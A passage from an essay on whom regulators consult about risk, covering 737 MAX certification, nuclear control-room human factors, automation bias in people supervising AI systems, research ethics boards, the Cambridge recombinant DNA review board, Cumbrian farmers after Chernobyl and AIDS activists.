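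The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found no study to support the four-second reaction time. The figure dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In the FAA's own studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second.

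Boeing tested pilots' responses to an MCAS misfire in a simulator. But the testers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the misfire, so the pilots had only one problem to deal with. An NTSB official told Claims Journal (2019) that the regulations permitted this. In a real failure, the faulty sensor also set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

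Three airline crews experienced the failure in flight. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, switched off the electric trim and flew on using the manual trim wheel. The next day, with a different crew flying the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, when they did not fully correct it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

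The FAA then told airlines which procedure to follow. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Electric trim later came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Knowing about the switches was not enough. The manual trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed and mis-trim increase, and JATR found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces.

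The two crashes were also failures of ordinary engineering. MCAS did not check one sensor against the other, and a cross-check would probably have prevented both accidents whatever the pilots did. A good systems engineer could have insisted on one without consulting a psychologist. But Boeing thought the simpler design was adequate because it expected the pilots to step in, and a human-factors scientist was best placed to challenge that assumption.

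### What the reviewers found, and whom they lacked

JATR found "very few human factors and human system integration experts" on the FAA's certification staff, though it gave no number. The agency was also short of staff in general. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while the Boeing unit that certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500.

More specialists would not have been enough by themselves, because advisers can't question assumptions they haven't seen. Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS over several documents, and the FAA's technical staff could not have learned key details from them. MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual for pilots during certification. As a result, the FAA board that evaluates pilot training wasn't fully aware of MCAS and couldn't properly judge what pilots needed to learn. JATR believed that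 closer FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design, but that judgement can't be tested.

Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how changes would work together in the whole aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) also wanted human-factors specialists, safety specialists and pilots to review hazards independently. A test pilot who has worked closely on a design may find it hard to imagine how another pilot could misunderstand it.

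JATR had a gap too, in maintenance expertise. The FAA asked it to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, and one of its seven subgroups had maintenance in its remit, according to the panel's chair, Christopher Hart, in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* (2019). The 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, but none had the expertise to answer the question. JATR admitted this and recommended a study, which was better than having experts in other subjects guess. The question was important. After the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer, but the aircraft took off the next day with its two angle-of-attack sensors still about 20 degrees apart.

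The NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots more than the staffing. It found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, had responded as Boeing's assessment predicted. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft and "robust tools and methods" for checking manufacturers' assumptions about pilots (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

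A committee appointed by the US transport secretary was less critical, concluding in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and that the process was effective. The experts it consulted agreed that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The committee described its work as collaborative and said it was not looking for fault, which may explain some of the difference in tone.

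The two panels disagree less about the facts than this suggests. JATR also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for amended designs, but it thought an aircraft could comply with every rule and still be unsafe. The committee itself recommended human-factors analysis of every safety-critical function that a design change affects, and tests involving multiple failures, flown by pilots who resemble the eventual users.

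### The 2020 law and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) quotes the sections on human factors:

- **Section 115** tells the FAA to write rules under which a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an existing airliner must assess failures across the whole aircraft, with realistic pilot response times.
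- **Section 119** orders an expert review of what the FAA and manufacturers assume about pilots, followed by any new rules that safety requires. After that, the FAA may not certify an airliner unless the manufacturer's response times have a technical basis, such as test data, and take account of the scientific consensus among human-factors experts.
- **Section 124** creates a human-factors education programme for the FAA's own staff.
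- **Section 128** gave the FAA a year to revise its policies so that manufacturers' evaluations use airline pilots with varying levels of experience.

The ban in section 119 takes effect only after the FAA issues the rules that follow the expert review, so its start date depends on how quickly the agency issues them.

Some of the law is now in force. In 2024 the FAA issued its *System Safety Assessments* rule, a revision of 25.1309 that JATR had asked it to speed up. The agency has since changed its procedures to keep companies from interfering with employees who certify on the FAA's behalf, according to its 2026 *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*.

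The staffing figures are less encouraging. The FAA's safety organisation had 7,477 employees in January 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*, it hired 60 safety engineers in the 2025 fiscal year and lost 91. It plans to hire 90 in 2026. Its staffing plan forecasts numbers only for inspectors and engineers, and its examples of engineering disciplines are airframes, systems and equipment, propulsion and flight test. The forecasts therefore can't show whether the shortage of human-factors specialists has eased.

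### Choosing pilots for a test

Five years after the law passed, GAMA still found no guidance that explained in detail how to choose a representative set of pilots. Its voluntary 2025 guide tries to provide that detail. Manufacturers' own human-factors staff wrote it, under a chairman from Boeing.

The guide reverses its order of preference for pilots as a design matures. In early development, the first choice is a development test pilot, who can fly an unfinished aircraft and explain its faults to engineers. For a certification test, airline pilots come first and development test pilots last. A test pilot who helped to develop the design or write the test scenarios should not take part. Test pilots with substantial airline experience can stand in for airline pilots if the regulator agrees.

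GAMA recommends three to five crews, and more than three if a feature is new or complex. The crews should include captains and first officers, with some pilots close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000 hours. Both pilots in a crew should come from the same airline, so that differences in company procedures don't distort the results. The sample should cover two or three backgrounds if culture or language could affect how a pilot reads a label. It should include people about 5 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches tall if reach matters.

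All the pilots need training on the new equipment first. Otherwise the manufacturer could blame any mistake on lack of training. But the training mustn't dwell on a particular alert, or the pilots will expect it.

Three to five crews can reveal a common problem but will often miss a less common one. If a proportion p of all crews would mishandle a failure, the chance that at least one of n test crews does so is

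1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with five crews has an 87% chance of revealing a mistake that one crew in three would make, but only a 41% chance of revealing a mistake that one in ten would make. With three crews, the chance of catching the rarer mistake falls to 27%. A manufacturer would need 29 crews to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. So a clean result from five crews is only weak evidence that pilots will almost always cope, as safety assessments assume when they rely on them.

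Testing more pilots is expensive, and airline pilots have other work. Repeated failures in a simulator can also tire them, reduce their confidence or teach them a response that is wrong for the aircraft they normally fly. Much of the missing evidence must therefore come from research on other aircraft and from airline records, which human-factors scientists know how to interpret.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

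The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson forty years earlier. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

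The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards made plants review their control rooms for human-factors problems. In 1994 it published NUREG-0711, its guide for staff who review an applicant's human-factors work. The current version, from 2012, has twelve elements, starting with the plan for the human-factors programme and the team's qualifications. Later elements cover how tasks are divided between people and machines, staffing, procedures and training, and the last covers monitoring how operators perform once the plant is running.

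One element requires the applicant to use its risk analysis to identify the human actions that matter most to safety, and to show that operators can perform them in the time available. If the FAA had used such a procedure, the list would obviously have included "the pilot corrects the trim within four seconds". Another element is a full test of the control room. The NRC wants the participants to be licensed operators and excludes members of the design organisation.

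The main difference from aviation is that a nuclear applicant has to present a human-factors programme for the whole plant, which makes an omission easier to see. Boeing could leave MCAS out of its work under 25.1302, and the question of human factors then hardly arose. NUREG-0711 is guidance, though, and applicants can propose other methods. Too few new reactors have started up in the United States since 1994 for their accident record to show whether the guide has made them safer.

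### When the safeguard is a person watching an AI system

Developers of AI systems often assume, as Boeing did, that a person will catch the system's mistakes. For an AI system, that person may be a doctor, an analyst or an operator who checks its output. A safety assessment has to treat the person as a component with a failure rate, which somebody must estimate.

Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an imagined infusion pump that uses AI to control a patient's insulin. Some people in every group expected it to reduce human error. The researchers call that assumption overly simple, citing accident investigations and studies of earlier automation. In one version of their scenario, the pump programmes itself and alerts the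 nurse to step in only when information it already has suggests that the standard treatment may not work. A nurse who relied on those alerts would get no warning of a problem the system had failed to detect, such as a wrong sensor reading.

Even a supervisor who looks at every output may still accept a wrong one because a machine produced it, an error psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, they classified about 80% of scans correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified only 20% correctly, and the most experienced 46%.

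Training people about AI does not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of such training. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who got sound advice scored 85%. Both experiments included many more errors than a good system would make, which may have put some participants on their guard. People may check less carefully in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

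These results change how many AI errors we should expect a supervisor to miss. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If the supervisor catches 80% of the errors, in line with their overall accuracy, four get through. If they catch 46%, about eleven do. A safety assessment therefore needs to know how often supervisors are right when the system is wrong, which can't be seen from their accuracy over all cases.

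The aviation cases suggest how to get that figure. The test participants should be people who would supervise the system, including new supervisors, and not the developer's own staff. They should work at their normal pace, with the usual interruptions and no warning of which outputs are wrong. Practitioners can describe a normal shift and say which errors would look plausible. A human-factors specialist can use that to design the test and decide how many participants it needs. Both depend on the developer to tell them how the system fails. The FAA's staff lacked that information about MCAS.

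If supervisors miss too many errors, more training is the cheapest remedy but usually a weak one. JATR preferred designing the hazard out first, then adding warnings, and relying on training and procedures last. Boeing's own instructions for safe design also put removing a hazard ahead of relying on the pilot, but Boeing did not follow them with MCAS.

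## Ethicists and lay members in research oversight

Ethicists and lay members mainly help judge whether a risk is acceptable, and in research on people their judgement can be binding. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded studies on people before they begin, which gives its members more power than the FDA's advisers.

### Weighing risk to participants against benefit

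Suppose researchers testing a drug for early Alzheimer's disease also want to take spinal fluid from each participant three times, to measure proteins in it. The board must first consider whether they could learn the same thing with less risk, for instance from two samples or a blood test. US rules then require the remaining risks to be reasonable in relation to any benefit to the participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. The board also checks that the researchers will choose participants fairly and that people will understand what they are agreeing to.

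Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, argues that when a trial includes both an experimental drug and spinal taps done only for research, boards should judge the two separately. The drug's possible benefit to participants can offset its risks, but the taps can't help them, so only the value of the knowledge can justify the taps. If a board judged them together, it could use the drug's promise to justify any number of unpleasant tests.

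If one spinal tap in ten causes a bad headache, a study that gives 300 participants three taps each will cause about 90 headaches. A neurologist can supply the rate, and a statistician can say how much information the study would lose by dropping the third tap. Neither has special authority on whether the extra measurements are worth another 30 headaches.

Under the rules, a board also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board therefore protects the people in a study but not those whom somebody might later harm with its results.

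### Two compulsory seats

Section 46.107 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a board to have at least five members, including one whose "primary concerns are in nonscientific areas" and one with no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. Neither member has to be an ethicist. One person often fills both roles, so a board can lawfully consist of four of a university's own scientists and one outsider. The board cannot hold a full meeting without a non-scientist, but it can meet without the unaffiliated member.

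There is no settled definition of a non-scientist. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the FDA use almost the same wording in their regulations, but their guidance gives different definitions and examples, according to HHS's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*. A board that answers to both agencies may have to check the same person against two definitions.

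Non-scientists tend to say little in review board meetings. In *The Silent Majority* (2012), Philip Candilis and colleagues analysed meetings at leading American medical centres and found that the chair and the members assigned to present each study did most of the talking. In *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* (2012), Charles Lidz and colleagues found that community members were seldom assigned to present studies and participated less in discussion than other members. The two findings are probably connected, because members who don't present will tend to speak less when presenters do most of the talking, however much they know.

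In interviews, many non-scientist members say their main job is to make sure an ordinary person could understand the consent form. That work is useful, and scientists are often bad at it. But a clearer form doesn't make a spinal tap safer, and a member who reads only the form leaves the scientists to weigh the risks.

Recordings of meetings can't show whether a board would have decided differently without its outside members. Boards usually ask for changes instead of rejecting a study, so any effect of outside members would mostly be on which changes the board requests. A fair test would give the same studies to boards with and without outside members and compare the changes each requested.

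### A regulator with a lay majority

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos, gives outsiders much more weight. The 1990 Act that created it bars doctors, and people involved in embryo research or fertility treatment, from serving as chair or deputy chair. These professionals must make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half. They therefore need outside support to win a vote, unlike the scientists on an American review board, who can always outvote a lone non-scientist.

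The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 followed a 1984 report by a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point the first trace of the future spine appears, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. Embryologists could tell the committee when these events happen, but not why any of them should mark the limit. Warnock also wanted a number because inspectors could check it. A rule against using embryos that could feel pain, for example, would have left clinics and inspectors arguing about each case.

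A lay majority means that professionals have to explain themselves in terms an outsider can follow and that the people who want a licence cannot control the body that grants it, though it doesn't guarantee better decisions.

### The Cambridge citizens' board

In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genes from different species and grow them in a host, usually a bacterium. Nobody knew whether an altered bacterium could escape and make people ill, and no ethics committee protected the laboratory's neighbours.

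Biologists had discussed precautions at a conference at Asilomar, California, the year before. Three of the 155 participants were lawyers and one was a medical ethicist, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then issued guidelines that graded laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure, and Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory.

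Some Harvard biologists objected, and a local newspaper put the plan on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with the university for years, called public hearings. In July the city council voted 5 to 4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* records. The council later extended the ban. It also asked the city manager to set up a review board.

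James Sullivan (1976), the city manager, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council. He had considered mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds.

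Sullivan instead appointed nine residents:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on science and environmental policy at Tufts University

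None of the Cambridge panel's members did recombinant DNA research, but they were not a random sample of the city's residents, since they included two doctors, a nurse and an engineer. The health commissioner soon gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members.

The members met every two weeks for more than four months. They heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, and members questioned experts from both sides. In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977) thought the opposing experts had been essential, and credited the board with encouraging every member to help define the unresolved issues. In Collins and Evans's terms, the members were acquiring interactional expertise.

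The members judged how well the experts' claims were supported. In comments printed with Park and Thacher's article, Krimsky recalled that many assurances of safety rested on analogies and assumptions instead of hard data. Some members also doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory.

The board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH required. In February 1977 the council passed almost all of its recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use a weakened host that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Institutions had to train staff, test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to monitor whether any survived in workers' intestines. Their safety committees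 had to include a technician and a community member. A new city committee would review every project, and a violation could bring a fine of $200 a day and close the laboratory.

The board's new chairman, Daniel Hayes, said it had taken the technical precautions from other groups' reports, and that the rule on weakened hosts came from a University of Michigan study (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). The members' own contribution was to decide how much caution to apply. A panel of biologists would have found it harder to set aside the concern that the universities might lose money or researchers. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, quotes the members' remark that a broad membership had kept out this "empathy factor".

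The caution had drawbacks. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge forbade work that he wanted to do and NIH allowed. Leber reports that Harvard's laboratory never housed a P3 experiment because NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time the laboratory was finished. The risk now looks smaller than the board feared, but its members had to decide with the evidence of 1976. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was there, says the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

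Cambridge's rules also proved fragile. By 1979 the city committee had lost so many members that it could not lawfully enforce them, and a 1978 ordinance had repealed them by mistake. The city discovered this only when Biogen, then a new biotechnology company, asked about moving there in 1980. The company wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and it preferred strict but settled rules to the uncertainty of the surrounding towns. The city called back the old board, which found that leaky wooden sewers more than a century old served many buildings near the site. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer.

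Leber argues that later writers have turned Cambridge into a myth, presenting it as a more revolutionary model of public participation than it was. Many of the admiring accounts come from people with a stake in the story. Krimsky later wrote a history of the controversy, and Park and Thacher wrote for the magazine of a left-wing scientists' group that had testified to the board. But George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biologist who supported it, both praised the board's work when it reported. Meselson's only reservation was that the rule on weakened hosts was stricter than necessary.

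### Do ethicists have moral expertise?

Nobody sat on the Cambridge board as an ethicist, though Leber describes Krimsky as a philosopher of science. Whether the board needed one depends on what ethicists are good at. The ambitious argument for giving them a seat goes like this:

1. Some answers to a moral question are better supported than others.
2. Training in ethics makes people better at finding those answers.
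3. A committee that has to answer moral questions should include the people who are best at it.

The first premise can be modest. Even someone who thinks moral judgements only express feelings can agree that a board contradicts itself if it rejects one study as too risky but approves a riskier one with no greater benefit. Review boards already assume this when they give reasons for their decisions.

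Peter Singer defended the second premise in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, know the main moral concepts and theories, and can think about moral problems full-time. He therefore expected them to reach sound conclusions more often than people who have never studied the subject and have little time for it. Singer did not think philosophers were better people, and he accepted that they also need to know the facts.

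The best-known experiments count against this plausible idea. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair of puzzles involved saving five people from a runaway trolley, either by diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person or by pushing one person into its path. People who read about the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. The order is morally irrelevant, so it shouldn't influence an expert, but it swayed the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

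In a second study by the same researchers, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), some participants had to wait and consider other ways of describing the case. This did not make their judgements more stable, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issue did no better. The experiments measure whether judgements are stable, not whether they are right, and members of a review board also have documents and colleagues who disagree with them. Philosophers may do better on cases they study in depth. But if Singer's argument is right, philosophers should have an advantage, and so far these experiments have not shown one.

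David Archard, a philosopher who has served on the HFEA, argues in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) that philosophers have no private source of moral knowledge. He says modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, because philosophers test a theory partly by checking whether its conclusions conflict with firm ordinary convictions, which other people hold too. He rejects several more familiar objections to philosophers' moral expertise. For example, he does not think it decisive that philosophers disagree or that morality may not be objective.

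That doesn't quite refute Singer. Everyone can recognise a simple valid inference, but logicians can follow long chains that other people cannot. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise of this sort, because they can develop ordinary convictions into a full set of judgements. He then challenges the third premise, arguing that philosophers should not want others to defer to them, because people should make up their own minds on moral questions and, in a democracy, settle public ones together. This is a good reason not to let an ethicist decide alone, but a weaker objection to giving one a seat, since the other members can hear the ethicist's argument and vote against it.

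The more modest case for ethicists is that they clarify arguments. An ethicist can notice that two members mean different things by "benefit", or that an argument for approving one study would also justify another that everyone finds outrageous. This requires skill with arguments but no special insight into the right verdict. For example, *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, shows where policy depends on ultimate values, the weight given to each, and attitudes to risk. It recommends that the public help settle those questions, since researchers can't get individual consent from everyone who might catch an escaped virus.

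If philosophers adjust their principles to fit whichever puzzle they read first, they may also be good at finding reasons for conclusions they already hold. A committee can guard against this by asking its ethicist for the best case on each side before anyone, including the ethicist, gives a verdict.

### The European Group on Ethics on AI

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is a standing body that advises the European Commission on ethics. The Commission's president appoints its members, who come from several disciplines, according to the University of Vienna's *Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies* (2023). The group works on request or on its own initiative. A secretariat helps define the question, a separate body gathers evidence, and the members write recommendations, which the Commission can reject.

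On 16 November 2026 the group published a joint statement on AI with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The Commission itself described a joint statement from the two groups as unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The advisers made four main recommendations:

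- Keep existing EU law strong and enforce it, including the AI Act.
- Match the pace of development and deployment to the danger, with stronger testing and human oversight for systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to withdraw.
- Build the capacity to evaluate AI models independently of the companies that make them.
- Develop a safety system that includes continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses.

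A technical panel could have given much of this advice. Aviation engineers rely on incident reports and near misses, and any safety engineer would want more testing of a system that is hard to switch off. The 737 MAX case also led to calls for independent evaluation.

A panel that considered only whether AI systems work as intended would have been less likely to raise concerns about human agency and democratic accountability. The advisers warn that individuals and whole societies are becoming dependent on AI. A system can create that dependence without malfunctioning, and the better it works, the more people will rely on it. Tests can measure a system's reliability, but someone has to argue that losing the ability to manage without it is a harm.

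An ethicist could also usefully have raised a problem in the statement's abstract. It calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for AI but also recommends a proportionate approach based on risk. A proportionate approach accepts some risk when the benefit is large enough, which an absolute requirement does not allow. The two are compatible only if "safe" means "safe enough", and then someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

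Scientists also signed the statement, so readers can't tell from it what the ethics group contributed. The group's own work is better evidence. In its earlier statement on AI, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018) objected to calling machines "autonomous" in the moral sense, because that kind of autonomy belongs to people, who can choose their own rules and answer for what they do. When an AI system causes harm, calling it autonomous can make it seem that no human was responsible.

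In September 2026 the group turned to AI that uses data from the brain and nervous system. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) reports that the group wanted regulators to look beyond individual devices and the privacy of their data. Companies can combine recordings from many devices and reuse them to develop AI models for different purposes. An engineer asked to assess one headset could show that it works and keeps its data secure without considering what a company might build from a million people's recordings.

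## Affected communities as advisers

An ethicist can argue on behalf of people whom a product might harm, but those people can also speak for themselves. They may know something the assessors don't, and they may have a right to a say because the risk falls on them. These two reasons for letting them advise a regulator often apply to the same person, so they are easy to confuse. When they apply to different people, the regulator has to decide which reason it is acting on.

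### Knowledge and exposure

People who live or work with a hazard notice things that an outsider would miss, which is one reason to put a nurse on a panel about infusion pumps. But if a researcher could learn all of this by spending a month with them, the regulator could read the researcher's report instead of appointing an adviser from the group.

The argument from exposure takes more steps:

1. Anyone who imposes a risk on other people owes them a justification.
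2. The usual justification is consent, as when a surgeon asks a patient before operating.
3. Nobody can get consent from a whole coastline, and if every resident had a veto, no oil tanker would ever sail.
4. A share in the decision is the nearest practical substitute.

The residents are asking for influence, which a researcher's report can't give them. They can vote for the government that appoints the regulator, but this gives them less influence when a small group bears the risk and millions of others benefit than when the risk falls evenly on all voters. People who buy petrol can easily outvote a fishing town in Alaska. The argument for influence supports giving exposed people a say but not a veto, because they have interests of their own, and a town may be happy to push a risk onto the next one.

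A regulator that wants community members for their knowledge should pick them deliberately, for the variety of what they have seen. Two well-chosen farmers may be enough, whether or not other farmers would have voted for them. When members are included because they are exposed to the risk, how they got their seats matters a great deal, but they need no special knowledge when they start.

### What the Cumbrian farmers knew

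In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on long interviews with the sheep farmers there. Scientists and politicians at first called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Its scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but it became indefinite. Six years later, restrictions still covered about 150 Cumbrian farms.

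The forecast was based on a model of alkaline clay, where caesium binds to the soil and plants can't take it up. On that soil, sheep would eat the contaminated grass once and their radioactivity would then fall. But the Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants kept taking it up and sheep kept eating it. Scientists had studied how peat erodes and how deep substances sink into it, but not whether plants would keep taking up caesium from it.

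The farmers' knowledge was about sheep and grass. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture so that the caesium would leave their bodies. Valley grass is so scarce that, as one farmer put it, a flock would reduce it to "a desert in days", and the damage would carry over into later breeding seasons. Scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would help. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

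Farmers also saw how rough the measurements were. One recalled a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the official tested them again. Readings were hard to take because the official had to hold the counter against each sheep's backside, and the sheep jumped about.

The most damaging mistake was about peat, and farmers did not catch it. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known about it and warned the government, but that people who thought like physicists dominated the official advice. Wynne regards who knew what as unsettled. If the ecologists were right, a better mix of scientists could have corrected the forecast, while the farmers were the people to ask about the fences and the valley grass.

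Many of the farmers blamed the nearby Sellafield nuclear site instead of Chernobyl. Scientists disputed this by citing the ratio of two forms of caesium, which is about ten to one in Sellafield's older material and two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. The farmers were therefore wrong to rule out Chernobyl, but right that the official account was too simple. They had also asked for hilltop measurements taken before 1986, which would have helped to settle the matter, but the ministry never produced any.

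The case also shows that people can be exposed to a risk without having relevant knowledge, and can have that knowledge without being exposed. The ban protected people who ate lamb, who bore the health risk but knew nothing about hill farming. The farmers had relevant knowledge and stood to lose their livelihoods, while the ecologists had relevant knowledge but nothing at stake.

Collins and Evans treat the farmers as uncertified experts, so they read Cumbria as a case about knowledge. Wynne (2008) lists Collins and Evans among the critics who have misread his work, and asks whether the issue is expertise at all or people's "concerns and meanings". On his account, the farmers resented outsiders who disrupted their way of life without understanding it, and making better use of their advice about sheep would not have removed that resentment. In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher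 Education reviewer doubted that the story needs so much theory about social identity. For choosing advisers, the failed bentonite trial is enough to show that the farmers' knowledge mattered.

### AIDS activists and clinical trials

In the late 1980s, American AIDS patients and their allies set out to change how researchers tested drugs. Researchers wanted "clean" data from participants who were alike, took no other medicines and often had never tried an earlier treatment. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an infection and could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. Sutton's roommate was putting off treatment to remain a "pure subject" for a better trial later.

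Activists knew that such rules led some patients to lie to get into trials and others to secretly take extra medicines once they were in. Suppose a drug helps 20 patients in every 100, and a quarter of the placebo group secretly obtain it. About 5 in every 100 of the placebo group will then benefit too, so the trial will show a benefit of only 15 in 100. A researcher who had never spoken frankly with participants might trust the data and conclude that the drug was weak.

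The activists learned the science so that they would be heard. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't know, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but that Harrington became a "very sophisticated important contributor". Richman's account fairly describes someone acquiring interactional expertise.

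The activists also joined a dispute among experts. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on trials, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clear answer, with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the varied conditions of ordinary practice. Activists took the pragmatic side, and some biostatisticians backed them. The activists argued that broader trials would be fairer, because more people could get experimental drugs, and more informative, because the results would apply to the patients who would eventually take the drugs. Researchers came to accept wider entry criteria, more varied participants and the use of other medicines during a trial. Activists won voting seats on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug trials.

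It is hard to say how much of this the activists achieved by being right, because they also had power. Demonstrations at FDA headquarters in 1988 and at NIH in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people, and researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules. Some leading activists later moved back towards supporting stricter trials, when the benefits of the existing drugs came into doubt and they wanted firmer evidence. Patients' needs from a trial can change within a few years, so a regulator has to consult them more than once.

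Research ethics had mostly been about protecting people from risk. Unusually for people exposed to a risk, the activists claimed a right to accept it.

### The Prince William Sound council

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, now in Title 33 of the U.S. Code. The Act notes a widespread belief that complacency in industry and government had contributed to the spill, and it proposes involving local citizens as a remedy, modeled on a similar arrangement at Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Shetland.

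The result was the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). PWSRCAC's *community involvement versus big oil* justifies the council on the grounds that the citizens "with the most at risk" should have a say in decisions that could affect them. Many of them also know the water well because they fish in it.

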